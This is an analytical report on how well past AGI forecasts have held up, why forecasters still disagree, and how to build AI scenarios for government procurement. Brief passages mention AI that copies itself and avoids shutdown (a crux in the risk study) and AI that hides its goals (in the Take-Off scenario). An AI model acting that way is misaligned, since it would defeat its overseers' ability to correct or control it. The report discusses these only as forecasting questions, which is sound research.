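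The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these in September 2026. Nobody has formally validated the solution, so the forecast can't be scored yet, but Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

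Company leaders look much worse on another scorecard. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent public claims. Of the five it had settled by September, only one came true, and the four failures include claims by Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei. The site chose the claims itself and has AI models check the verdicts, so the 20% success rate means very little, but the individual cases are more useful. The site counts Amodei's claim that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 as a miss, but by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code Anthropic merged. The forecast therefore came true at his own company no more than 11 months late, which fits Todd's description well. It is less clear whether it has come true anywhere else.

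The AI 2027 scenario was too fast overall. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with events and found that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, 2026). At that pace, something the scenario placed two years ahead would take about three. Todd cites a later estimate from the group of 70–90%. The pace varied widely by measure, however. AI companies' revenue ran ahead of the scenario, as the table shows, while Naam's figures for real work put progress far behind it.

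In January 2026, Cotra predicted how long the year's longest time horizon would be. By early March, her figure already seemed clearly too conservative, she writes in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

Most of these graders marked their own forecasts or their own institution's. The State of AI Report also grades its own predictions, and its generous decision to count Kimi K3 as a hit shows how much discretion a grader can have. A grader who admits an error isn't necessarily impartial either. Todd's conclusion that he was too slow supports his view that AGI may be close. An outside grader with no opinion on AGI would be more convincing, but people willing to spend weeks grading forecasts usually have an opinion on it.

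### Few forecasts of concentration or open models

There is very little record of how past forecasts did on the government's other two questions. Steinhardt's 2021 project had six questions, according to his *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting*. Two were geopolitical, about how much computing different countries and organisations would use. That is close to what a buyer worried about concentration needs to know, but he left both questions out when he graded the first year.

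In autumn 2025, 52 forecasters on Metaculus expected between four and eight frontier labs at the end of that year, with a central estimate of 5.56. A search found no published outcome. The count of about three developers within five ECI points can't be used to check the forecast, because it uses a different definition and comes from a year later. Even a clear result would only have tested a forecast made a few months ahead.

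Kokotajlo's 2021 essay included one relevant prediction, that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024. The restrictions came in late 2022, so he was right about the policy, but his date was more than a year too late. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI* collects confident statements by other people that China had neither the resources nor the interest to compete for AGI, and describes the surprise when Chinese models turned out to be open. The quotations were picked after the fact, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate, but they show that some people who followed AI closely were wrong about which countries would matter.

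Two forecasts about open models have clear results. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected open models to fade as the leading labs pulled ahead. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), named after his essay, grades this as clearly wrong. Its writer says AI probably generated more than 30% of the text, but the small gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the leading closed models supports the grade. Dborin's line, the joke forecast that open models would catch up on 3 December 2026, was too optimistic about them. A forecast that open models would stay a few months behind would have been more accurate than either.

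Aschenbrenner also predicted $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026. A spring discussion of *How did Leo do* calls this his clearest miss, because the best figure then was $60 billion. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion between them. The forecast therefore came true almost exactly on time if he meant the two leaders combined, but failed if he meant a single company.

Most of the forecasts that have been scored were about benchmarks, so they give an adviser no good reason to trust anyone's five-year forecast of how many developers will be left, including the 64% forecast.

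### From benchmarks to AGI and the economy

One argument is that people who underestimated benchmarks for five years have probably underestimated AGI too, because both forecasts depend on how fast they think AI is improving. A panelist who expected a programming score of 33% to take five years, and saw it within weeks, was wrong about the pace, and she presumably relied on the same belief when she chose a date for AGI. Most of the large errors in forecasts of AI capability have also been in the same direction, so they don't look random.

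The main objection is that AGI also requires work that a computer can't grade, and AI has improved more slowly at that work, judging by Epoch's office trials. Forecasters who were badly wrong about the MATH benchmark could therefore still be right about how long it will take AI to run a benefits office.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss because the number of US radiologists rose 17% between 2014 and 2023. But hospitals may keep hiring radiologists even if software reads scans well, so the increase is a better test of his advice than of his claim about AI's skill. Todd points out that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Revenue exceeded the superforecasters' estimate, but by a much smaller margin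 than benchmark results did.

This reply also has a weakness, because nobody expected large effects on GDP by 2026. Their absence is therefore little help in choosing between a forecast that they will come in 2030 and a forecast that they never will.

Past errors support moving LEAP's date earlier and the AI Futures Project's later, but not by any particular amount. The Hypermind forecasters thought a score of 50% on MATH would take nearly four years, and it took less than one. Applying the same fourfold correction to LEAP's median of 2050 gives 2032. The AI Futures Project has expected progress to be faster than it was, and at 65% of the predicted pace its forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 would move to mid-2028. Together the corrections would shrink a gap of more than 20 years to about four. However, the first assumes that forecasts of AGI are wrong by the same factor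 as forecasts of a mathematics test, and the second assumes that the group hasn't already allowed for its own error. The two forecasts also concern different milestones.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between how accurate participants were on the tournament's 38 questions and how likely they thought various disasters were by 2100. A good short-range record therefore doesn't yet show whose long-range forecasts to believe, at least about risk.

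A more direct test will come in 2030. Participants in the 2022 tournament gave the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. Hadshar and the institute report a median of 1% from the superforecasters and 9% from the AI experts, of whom only five answered. If Bostrom says yes, the superforecasters' Brier score will be 0.98 and the experts' 0.83. If he doesn't, the scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, and a difference that small will be almost no evidence of which group understood AI better.

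## Finding out why forecasters still disagree

Forecasters have seen the same benchmark results and METR charts, and many have admitted the same mistakes, yet their dates for AGI are still more than 20 years apart. Two people can reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree widely, so the gap doesn't prove that one side is reasoning badly.

### How the same evidence leaves people apart

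Bayes' rule is the standard way to change a probability when new evidence comes in. It is simplest with odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{AGI is near})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{AGI is not near})}$$

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. It measures how much likelier the evidence is if AGI is near than if it isn't.

Suppose the government asks two advisers, Ana and Ben, whether AGI will exist by the end of 2031. Ana says the chance is 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, and Ben says 10%, or 1 to 9. Then a new model comes out, and both consider its results three times as likely if AGI will exist by that date as if it won't. Ana's odds rise to 27 to 1, or 96%, and Ben's to 3 to 9, or 25%. Although they agree on how to interpret the results, the gap between their forecasts shrinks only from 80 percentage points to 71.

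More evidence of the same strength would eventually bring Ana's and Ben's forecasts together. After four such results, Ben would be at 90%, where Ana started. But the results have to be independent, so four benchmark records set by one model wouldn't be enough.

The gap can also widen. Suppose the new model solves research mathematics but still does ordinary office work badly. Ana thinks this mixture is three times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't. Ben thinks it is only half as likely, because if AGI were near, he would expect a model this good at mathematics to be decent at office work too. If both update by Bayes' rule, Ana rises to 96% and Ben falls to 5%, which leaves them 91 points apart.

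People also differ in how much they trust whoever reports the evidence. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace sharply changed the AI Futures Project's dates, but someone who distrusts the estimate because of the redactions would use a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely change their forecast.

### Eight weeks of organised argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether a long, well-run argument would bring two opposed groups closer to agreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. The groups debated whether, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, rather than when AGI would arrive.

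The institute recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended many of the worried participants. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, both groups read, argued on a forum and held one-to-one video calls with the other side. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant put in 31.

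The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small movement came from the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

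The participants also looked for cruxes, or questions whose answers would change their views on the larger question. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The institute collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 questions and longer ones on four. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expect the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%. The median worried participant gave this event a 25% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1%. If it happened, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk about tenfold, to 1%, but that is a rise of less than one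 point and would barely narrow a gap of more than 20.

Arithmetic limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Take someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance. If she saw a 20% chance of learning something that would raise her figure to 1%, that possibility alone would contribute

$$0.2 \times 1\% = 0.2\%$$

which is already twice her total. At 0.1%, she can give such news a 10% chance at most. The same limit applies to Ben, who can't consistently say 10% today and also think it likely that next year's news will take him to 50%.

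The two groups also differed in what would change their minds. The worried participants cared most about progress in alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or an AI actually seeking power, and theoretical arguments rarely moved them. Each group paid close attention to its own peers. The median worried participant would put the risk at 6% if respected alignment researchers changed their minds about it, and at 32% if they didn't. The sceptics would put it at 1% if superforecasters as a group changed their minds, and at 0.02% if they didn't. It makes sense to trust people whose judgement you know, but a group will be slow to change its mind if its members are all waiting for one another to do so.

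Many events that make headlines would have changed the forecasts very little. US economic growth averaging above 4% until 2030 had no value as a crux for the median person in either group. The worried participants gave a 10% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the sceptics gave 20%. The worried participants' median forecast for catastrophe would be 20% if this happened and 24% if it didn't, while the sceptics' would stay at about 0.1% either way. AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026. If those results satisfy the question's exact wording, an event that both groups thought unlikely has happened, and it should have left them about as far apart as before.

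Both groups in this study thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90% and the worried participants' was 88%, so the study isn't evidence that experts can't agree on whether AGI is possible. The groups disagreed much more about how quickly the world would change. The worried participants' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the groups gave fairly similar chances of at least one of a set of very bad outcomes from AI, at 40% for the worried participants and 30% for the sceptics.

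With only 22 participants, the exact figures don't mean much. Nobody gave forecasts for several cruxes coming true together, so five alarming results in a row might shift forecasts more than a single one would.

### How much of the variation is disagreement

LEAP has a much larger group and asks about more ordinary things. If each panelist gives a range and not just one number, the total variation in a set of forecasts has two parts:

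$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within each forecast} + \text{variance between people's central estimates}$$

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in forecasts and each expert's own uncertainty for 49%, across the questions in LEAP's first three waves that allowed this calculation. If all the experts adopted the same central estimate but stayed as unsure as before, the variance would fall by about half. The standard deviation, which is closer to what a planner means by the width of a range, would fall by only 30%, so a government whose advisers agreed on a central estimate would still face most of its uncertainty.

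Forecasters can still disagree widely. The quarter of experts with the highest forecasts expected AI-discovered drugs to earn most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the quarter with the lowest forecasts expected less than 10%.

The panel's repeated question on AI's impact by 2040 shows how people move as news comes in. On the Forecasting Research Institute's ten-level scale, the average forecasts of people who answered both times were:

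| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

In nine months, with the same news available to all three groups, the gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

Individuals moved more than the averages suggest. While 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more. Some of those who went down may have read the year's events as Ben would. Others may have answered a vague scale differently the second time, which probably accounts for part of the change.

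### Disputes that better definitions can settle

Different definitions are the easiest cause of disagreement to test, because forecasters can agree on one and see how much they still disagree. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models drafted and human researchers checked, separates three events that people call the arrival of AGI: a capable system first exists, perhaps only inside the company that made it; businesses later use it widely; and later still, it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

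How people define AGI also affects the advice they give. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied widely with their definition of AGI and how much time they thought they had. Yet RAND finds substantial disagreement even among people who have similar training, work in the same organisation, and use the same definition and data. For example, forecasts by the AI Futures Project's forecasters differed by up to 26 months in August.

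The project's best-known opponents are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In 2025 they wrote a joint statement with some of the people who wrote the AI 2027 scenario, published in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply.

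Once they had this definition, the argument over whether AI is a normal technology mostly went away. Both sides said it is one until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal at all. They also agreed that:

- AI would probably saturate most existing benchmarks within a few years.
- In 2029 it might still fail to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

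Some of them had spent a two-day workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none.

They still disagreed about how anyone would get to strong AGI, which no definition will settle. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think developers can build it in a laboratory, because it would need a feedback loop with the real world, and that would limit the pace. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project calls this disagreement "paradigmatic" and expects the self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years.

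Part of the agreement is already out of date. When they signed the statement, the three AI 2027 authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. By November 2026 their group gave roughly even odds of something similar before 2028, barring a deliberate slowdown. The two sides may now have the near-term disagreement they couldn't find at the workshop, and the end of 2027 would be a good time to check who was right.

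In another RAND paper, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to turn a polarised argument over what to do about AGI into work on concrete plans. Yuan (2026), who introduced the paper to Chinese readers under the same title, describes one camp that insists on rapid progress and another that sees AI as a threat to human existence. Predd and colleagues argue that for humanity to benefit from AI, people living alongside it must keep meaningful control over their lives, and rival powers must remain stable enough for anyone to arrange this. Yuan adds that the United States and China share an interest in keeping their capacity for self-determination.

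Ana and Ben could both accept these goals today without agreeing on a date. They would still disagree about how soon the arrangements have to be ready. People who agree on the date may still disagree about how much control is enough, which is partly a question of values, so more evidence about AI won't answer it.

### Reference classes, incentives and selection

A reference class is a set of past cases that someone treats as similar to the present one. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from what happened to less intelligent species after humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. When forecasting AGI's effects on the economy, one person may think of electricity, which took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing,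 and another may think of ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

Different reference classes probably explain much of the gap between Ana's 90% and Ben's 10%, but the evidence comes mostly from people's own accounts of their reasoning. There was a direct effect in one person out of 22, a worried participant who lowered a forecast after learning more about how often other species had gone extinct once humans appeared.

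Some forecasters may habitually assume AGI is always about the same number of years away. RAND cites an analysis of a small set of old predictions, which tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years from the date of the prediction. LEAP's median of 2050 was 24 years off, and so was the 2047 that AI researchers gave in 2023. But a similar survey in 2022 gave 2060, which was 38 years off, so habit can't fully explain the forecasts.

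**Incentives** may explain why company leaders predict AGI so soon, since an early date helps them raise money and hire staff. The leaders of the top AI companies named dates between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than LEAP's median expert. However, LEAP found only small and rarely significant differences between its industry experts and its computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. This suggests that working in the industry doesn't strongly distort people's forecasts, though leaders have far more at stake than the average employee.

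The AI Futures Project sells no models, yet it forecasts AGI about as early as the companies do. Cause and effect may also be reversed, since someone who expects AGI soon has more reason to start an AI company. The sceptics have incentives too. Narayanan and Kapoor have announced in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they are expanding their essay into a book for 2027, so changing their minds now would be awkward. None of this shows that either side is insincere. Past accuracy is better evidence than motive, and company leaders have recently predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, while most panelists have predicted slower progress.

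The way a study selects its participants can greatly change the size of the disagreement it finds. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, a gap of less than three points. For the 2023 study, the institute chose people because they disagreed, and the gap for a slightly broader outcome was about 25 points. GPT-4's release between the tournament and the study may have contributed, but most of the increase must come from how participants were chosen. Quoting 25 points as the general gap between experts and superforecasters exaggerates it roughly tenfold.

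Selection explains less about AGI dates within LEAP, where forecasts hardly differ by type of expert. It could still affect the whole panel, because people who think AI is unimportant have little reason to answer monthly surveys about it.

### Finding a crux between two advisers

The government can adapt the institute's method for Ana and Ben in an afternoon or two.

1. Ana and Ben each write down a probability for the same fully worded question before hearing the other's. If the gap disappears once the wording is fixed, they can stop.
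2. Ana explains Ben's reasons until he accepts the explanation, and he does the same for hers. They note whether they differ about facts, about how AI progress works, or about values.
3. They list events that somebody can check within a year or so. For each one, they separately write down how likely it is, and what they would say about AGI if it happened and if it didn't.
4. They check that each set of numbers is consistent, using

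$$P(\text{AGI}) = P(C)\,P(\text{AGI} \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(\text{AGI} \mid \text{not } C)$$

where $C$ is the candidate event.

5. They calculate how far apart they expect to be afterwards and keep the event that closes most of the gap.

A useful candidate might be a trial in the benefits office. By December 2027, an AI system decides 500 old disputed claims, and senior caseworkers who don't know which decisions are the machine's send back no more of them than they do of their colleagues'. Invented answers could look like this:

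| | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2031, today's estimate | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Chance that the AI passes the trial | 80% | 20% | |
| AGI by the end of 2031, if it passes | 95% | 34% | 61 points |
| AGI by the end of 2031, if it fails | 70% | 4% | 66 points |

Both sets of answers are internally consistent. Ana's, for example, give 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. Using their own estimates of the chance of a pass, Ana expects a gap of 0.8 × 61 + 0.2 × 66 = 62 points after the trial, and Ben expects 0.2 × 61 + 0.8 × 66 = 65. The trial would therefore close about a fifth of the gap, roughly four times the share that the institute's best crux would close. A real pair of advisers would probably close less, but a trial in 2027 should be more informative for Ana and Ben's argument about 2031 than for one about 2100.

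Most of their first ideas will be worse than this. "The top ECI score passes 175 by the end of 2027" is nearly useless, because both advisers should expect it given the present trend. An AI-caused disaster might change Ben's mind completely, but it is a poor crux if he gives it a 0.2% chance. Some events would push Ana and Ben further apart. Rosenberg and colleagues call these divergent cruxes, and they are still worth discussing because they show where the two read the same evidence differently.

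The advisers should sign and date the table before the trial starts. Otherwise, if the AI passes, Ben may decide that disputed claims were never a good test, and if it fails, Ana may decide that the office used the wrong model. If they can't find an event that would narrow the gap between their forecasts by more than a few points before the contract is due, the government should stop waiting for them to agree.

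## Building scenarios from the three questions

The government can prepare for both Ana's future and Ben's without deciding which adviser is right. To do this it needs scenarios, which are coherent accounts of possible futures that planners use to test a plan rather than to predict what will happen. Choosing a few scenarios that cover the range is harder than writing one, because the answers on AGI, concentration and open models affect one another and some combinations hardly make sense.

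### The British method

The UK Government Office for Science uses morphological analysis, which means listing every combination of outcomes and then removing those that don't fit together. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes how the office did this in 2023 with more than 70 experts. The office collected 27 important and uncertain factors, such as investment, misuse and public sentiment, and grouped them under five headings: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. It then described two extremes for each heading. For capability in 2030, the low extreme was AI that improves gradually and only responds to requests, and the high extreme was an early AGI that sets its own goals.

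Five uncertainties with two extremes each give $2^5 = 32$ combinations. The office compared every extreme with every other and removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. If the experts decided that unsafe AI and heavy use can't go together, for example, they would remove $2^3 = 8$ combinations, because each of the other three uncertainties could still take either value. Thirteen combinations remained, and the experts voted to help pick five that were diverse and interesting enough. They weren't voting on likelihood, so the final five are not necessarily the most probable of the 13.

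The office then wrote a story for each of the five, allowing less extreme values. It left out any new UK policy so that departments could test their own policies against the stories.

### What three years settled

The Government Office for Science updated the set in June 2026. It kept the five uncertainties with small changes and added job losses as a sixth. Six uncertainties with two extremes each would give 64 combinations, but the new edition describes no second round of elimination or voting. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. For access, 1 means a few companies control the frontier and closed models are far ahead, and 5 means many companies compete and open models are about as good as closed ones.

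| 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Nearest 2026 scenario | Capability | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | Slow Burn | 1 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | Open Frontier | 1 | 5 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | Take-Off | 5 | 2 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | Augmented Growth (mostly new) | 3 | 3 |

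(An annex to the 2026 edition gives Slow Burn a 2 for access.)

The two sets of capability scores use different scales. In the 2026 edition, even a 1 means AI substantially more capable than the models of mid-2026. When the office wrote the first set, AI that only responds to requests was still a possible outcome for 2030. AI agents have since ruled that out, which is the clearest thing settled in those three years. The lowest score for use now means people and businesses use AI regularly.

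The 2023 edition also treated it as fairly certain that a few companies would stay at or near the frontier, and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The same three lead today. The edition gave Falcon and Mistral as examples of strong open models, but Chinese models have since overtaken both.

Three years of evidence ruled out the bottom of the range of AI capabilities but did not change the top. In the Take-Off scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. Nobody has yet settled how many developers will last, whether people will keep control of AI, whether it will mostly help workers or replace them, or how far governments will cooperate.

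The update also lost the 2023 scenario that scored 5 for both capability and access, which let a department test its plans against very advanced AI that anyone can download. In the 2026 set, open models catch up fully only in Open Frontier, where progress is slow. Yet open models have stayed within months of the frontier through several years of very fast progress, as the office acknowledges in its own annex.

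### How the three answers affect one another

The government's three questions have two answers each, which gives eight combinations. To judge which are coherent, an adviser first has to know how the answer to one question affects the answers to the others.

The effect of pace on the open-model lag is simple arithmetic:

$$\text{gap in capability} = \text{progress per year} \times \text{lag in years}$$

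| ECI points gained per year | Gap after a four-month lag | Lag that equals five points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 points | 12 months |
| 15 (the recent pace) | 5 points | 4 months |
| 30 | 10 points | 2 months |

If five points still correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, a model four months behind the leader can now do tasks half as long as the leader can. If the pace of progress doubled, it could do tasks only a quarter as long. Pace also affects the answer to the concentration question, which is the number of developers within five points of the top. If progress doubled, a developer that was still four months behind would drop out of the count. If progress slowed to five points a year, a developer nearly a year behind would still be included.

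There is some evidence that high costs favour a few developers, since only a handful of companies own or rent enough chips to compete. But the Government Office for Science points out that followers may catch up if costs or shortages rise far enough to stall the leaders. On the earlier spending figures for concentration, staying a year behind the leader would cost 81 billion dollars in 2031. If the leader's budget froze at its 2027 level of 9 billion and algorithms kept improving, staying a year behind would cost 3 billion, which many more companies could pay.

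Open models could plausibly catch up in a slowdown, because followers can copy a leader that has stopped moving, but this is a judgement, since all the measurements of the lag come from years of fast progress. The outcome would also depend on what caused the slowdown. If everyone ran out of useful training data, followers should reach the same point as the leaders, but a chip shortage could hurt followers more because they have fewer chips. In Open Frontier, a conflict in East Asia disrupts the chip supply and businesses turn to cheaper open models, which take less computing to run. But those models would still have to be trained, and the strongest ones now come from Chinese developers, who are already short of chips.

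The effect of AGI on open models is the hardest to judge, and two published scenarios disagree about it. In the British Take-Off, a partnership between the US government and the leading companies controls the best systems, and the main developers protect their weights by no longer publishing them. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, also has a scenario called Take-off. In it, an American company publishes an open model that it claims is AGI, though the model is already five months out of date. The company's Chinese competitor later publishes two of its own three superintelligent models because it fears American dominance more than misuse. Both scenarios are coherent, and there is no evidence yet to choose between them.

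### The eight combinations

In this table, "few" means three or fewer developers are within five points of the top, and "close" means open models are at most a year behind.

| Short name | AGI by end of 2031 | Developers | Open models | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated AGI | Yes | Few | Far behind | Automated research extends the lead and governments restrict releases |
| AGI with a fallback | Yes | Few | Close | The leaders pull ahead, but somebody keeps publishing recent models |
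| Widespread AGI | Yes | Many | Close | Methods spread quickly and followers can rent enough chips |
| Closed AGI race | Yes | Many | Far behind | Governments ban open weights and leave the developers in business |
| Today, extended | No | Few | Close | Present conditions last |
| Rented AI | No | Few | Far behind | Money for open models runs out |
| Open field | No | Many | Close | Progress slows and followers catch up |
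| Closed field | No | Many | Far behind | Many developers reach the top and none near it publishes |

The two combinations with many developers and weak open models are the least coherent. Several of the companies just behind the three leaders are Chinese and publish their weights, so a wider field would probably include at least one of them. An adviser could drop both combinations for this reason, but should record it, because a ban on open weights in both the United States and China would make them coherent again.

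"No AGI" covers a huge range of outcomes, from a complete halt in progress to Transformation Economy, a scenario in which AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks and unemployment reaches recession levels. That scenario still counts as "no AGI" because its AI matches the average person, while the 2031 question requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every desk job. A benefits office that read "no AGI" as "not much change" would be badly unprepared, so whoever writes the scenarios should state a pace of progress for each "no".

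### How other groups divided up the future

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), offers a simple scale for that choice: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It treats all four as plausible. The British set doesn't include a stall. A buyer should add one, because if progress stalled, a model bought in 2027 would still be close to the best available in 2031, and a long contract would look much better than it does now.

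The two sets are not fully independent. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's first-named author, is on the Government Office for Science's list of outside experts. The OECD paper also contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, according to a summary in the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. A planner should therefore not count agreement among the three publications as three separate opinions.

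CFG arranges its five scenarios, each with two endings, on a grid. Progress is either fast, because AI automates research, or gradual, and development is either centralised under one dominant actor or spread among several. In Plateau, the slowest scenario, useful training data and investors' money both run short, and progress levels off by late 2026. Neither shortage has stopped progress since CFG finished the scenarios in April 2025, but a planner could still use Plateau with a later date. In the two British scenarios with a slowdown, progress slows only after 2028.

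The grid simplifies a larger exercise. CFG began with 25 factors, kept the nine that seemed most relevant to decisions and least dependent on one another, and treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives $2^9 = 512$ combinations. It published four rules for eliminating some of them, which by themselves would leave 210. CFG's staff then grouped the rest into about ten types by judging which futures were similar, so most of the reduction came from their judgment of what matters.

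Publishing the rules lets outsiders find mistakes in them. One rule excludes scenarios without a treaty that combine a clear front-runner, at least a year ahead of every competitor, with a narrow American lead over China. These conditions conflict if the front-runner is American. But CFG defines a narrow lead as an American developer being less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, so a Chinese front-runner would satisfy both. The rule therefore excludes, apparently by accident, scenarios in which China leads by at least a year.

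CFG also deliberately left out any future with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. This makes sense for people who write security rules, but a benefits office deciding whether to run an open model most needs to consider the omitted future, because that is the one in which running an open model works out well.

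### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

The Government Office for Science treats the likelihood of its five scenarios as outside the scope of its work. One reason to leave it out is that the scenarios overlap and the world could move from one into another, so their probabilities wouldn't add up to 100%. Another is that a reader who sees 60% next to one scenario may prepare for that one and skip the rest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compares AGI to a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001. Defence planners prepare for such events even when they think them unlikely, without first agreeing on the odds.

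However, people who are given no probabilities supply their own. The British health department adapted the 2026 scenarios for its planning and treated advanced AI as a given. It used Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and dropped the two scenarios in which progress slows. It is unclear whether the department thought a slowdown unlikely or only wanted harder tests. One of the dropped scenarios, Open Frontier, was the only one in which open models fully catch up. The Government Office for Science does give some probabilities in words. It expects the frontier to stay highly concentrated and calls it "unlikely" that AI will conclusively disappoint.

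Vivid detail makes this worse. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The longer story got the higher estimates, although it can't be more likely than one of its own parts. Take-Off combines at least six developments, including automated research, a nationalised Chinese AI industry and an AI that hides its goals. If each had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story would have a chance of only

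$$0.8^6 \approx 26\%$$

and a reader who found every step believable would probably guess much higher.

The government can avoid most of these problems by assigning probabilities to the eight combinations and not to the stories. Exactly one combination will turn out to be true, so the probabilities must add up to 100%. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on how the answers are linked, but Ana gives AGI a 90% chance and Ben gives it 10%. Both might put the chance of few developers at 80% with AGI and 60% without it. With AGI, they might put the chance that open models are close to closed ones at 40% if there are few developers and 65% if there are many. Without AGI, those chances would be 65% and 90%.

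| | Ben | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Gated AGI | 5% | 43% |
| AGI with a fallback | 3% | 29% |
| Widespread AGI | 1% | 12% |
| Closed AGI race | 1% | 6% |
| Today, extended | 35% | 4% |
| Rented AI | 19% | 2% |
| Open field | 32% | 4% |
| Closed field | 4% | under 1% |

The guesses about how the three questions are linked are invented, but they fit the earlier estimates. Combined with a 20% chance of AGI, they give a 64% chance that AI development is concentrated among a few developers and a 69% chance that open models are close behind closed ones.

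Treating the three questions as unrelated would understate the chance of gated AGI, which is probably the worst outcome for the benefits office because it would have few suppliers and no good model of its own to fall back on. If the chance of AGI is 20%, ignoring the links between the questions puts the chance of gated AGI at 0.20 × 0.64 × 0.31, or 4%. Including them raises it to 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.60, or nearly 10%.

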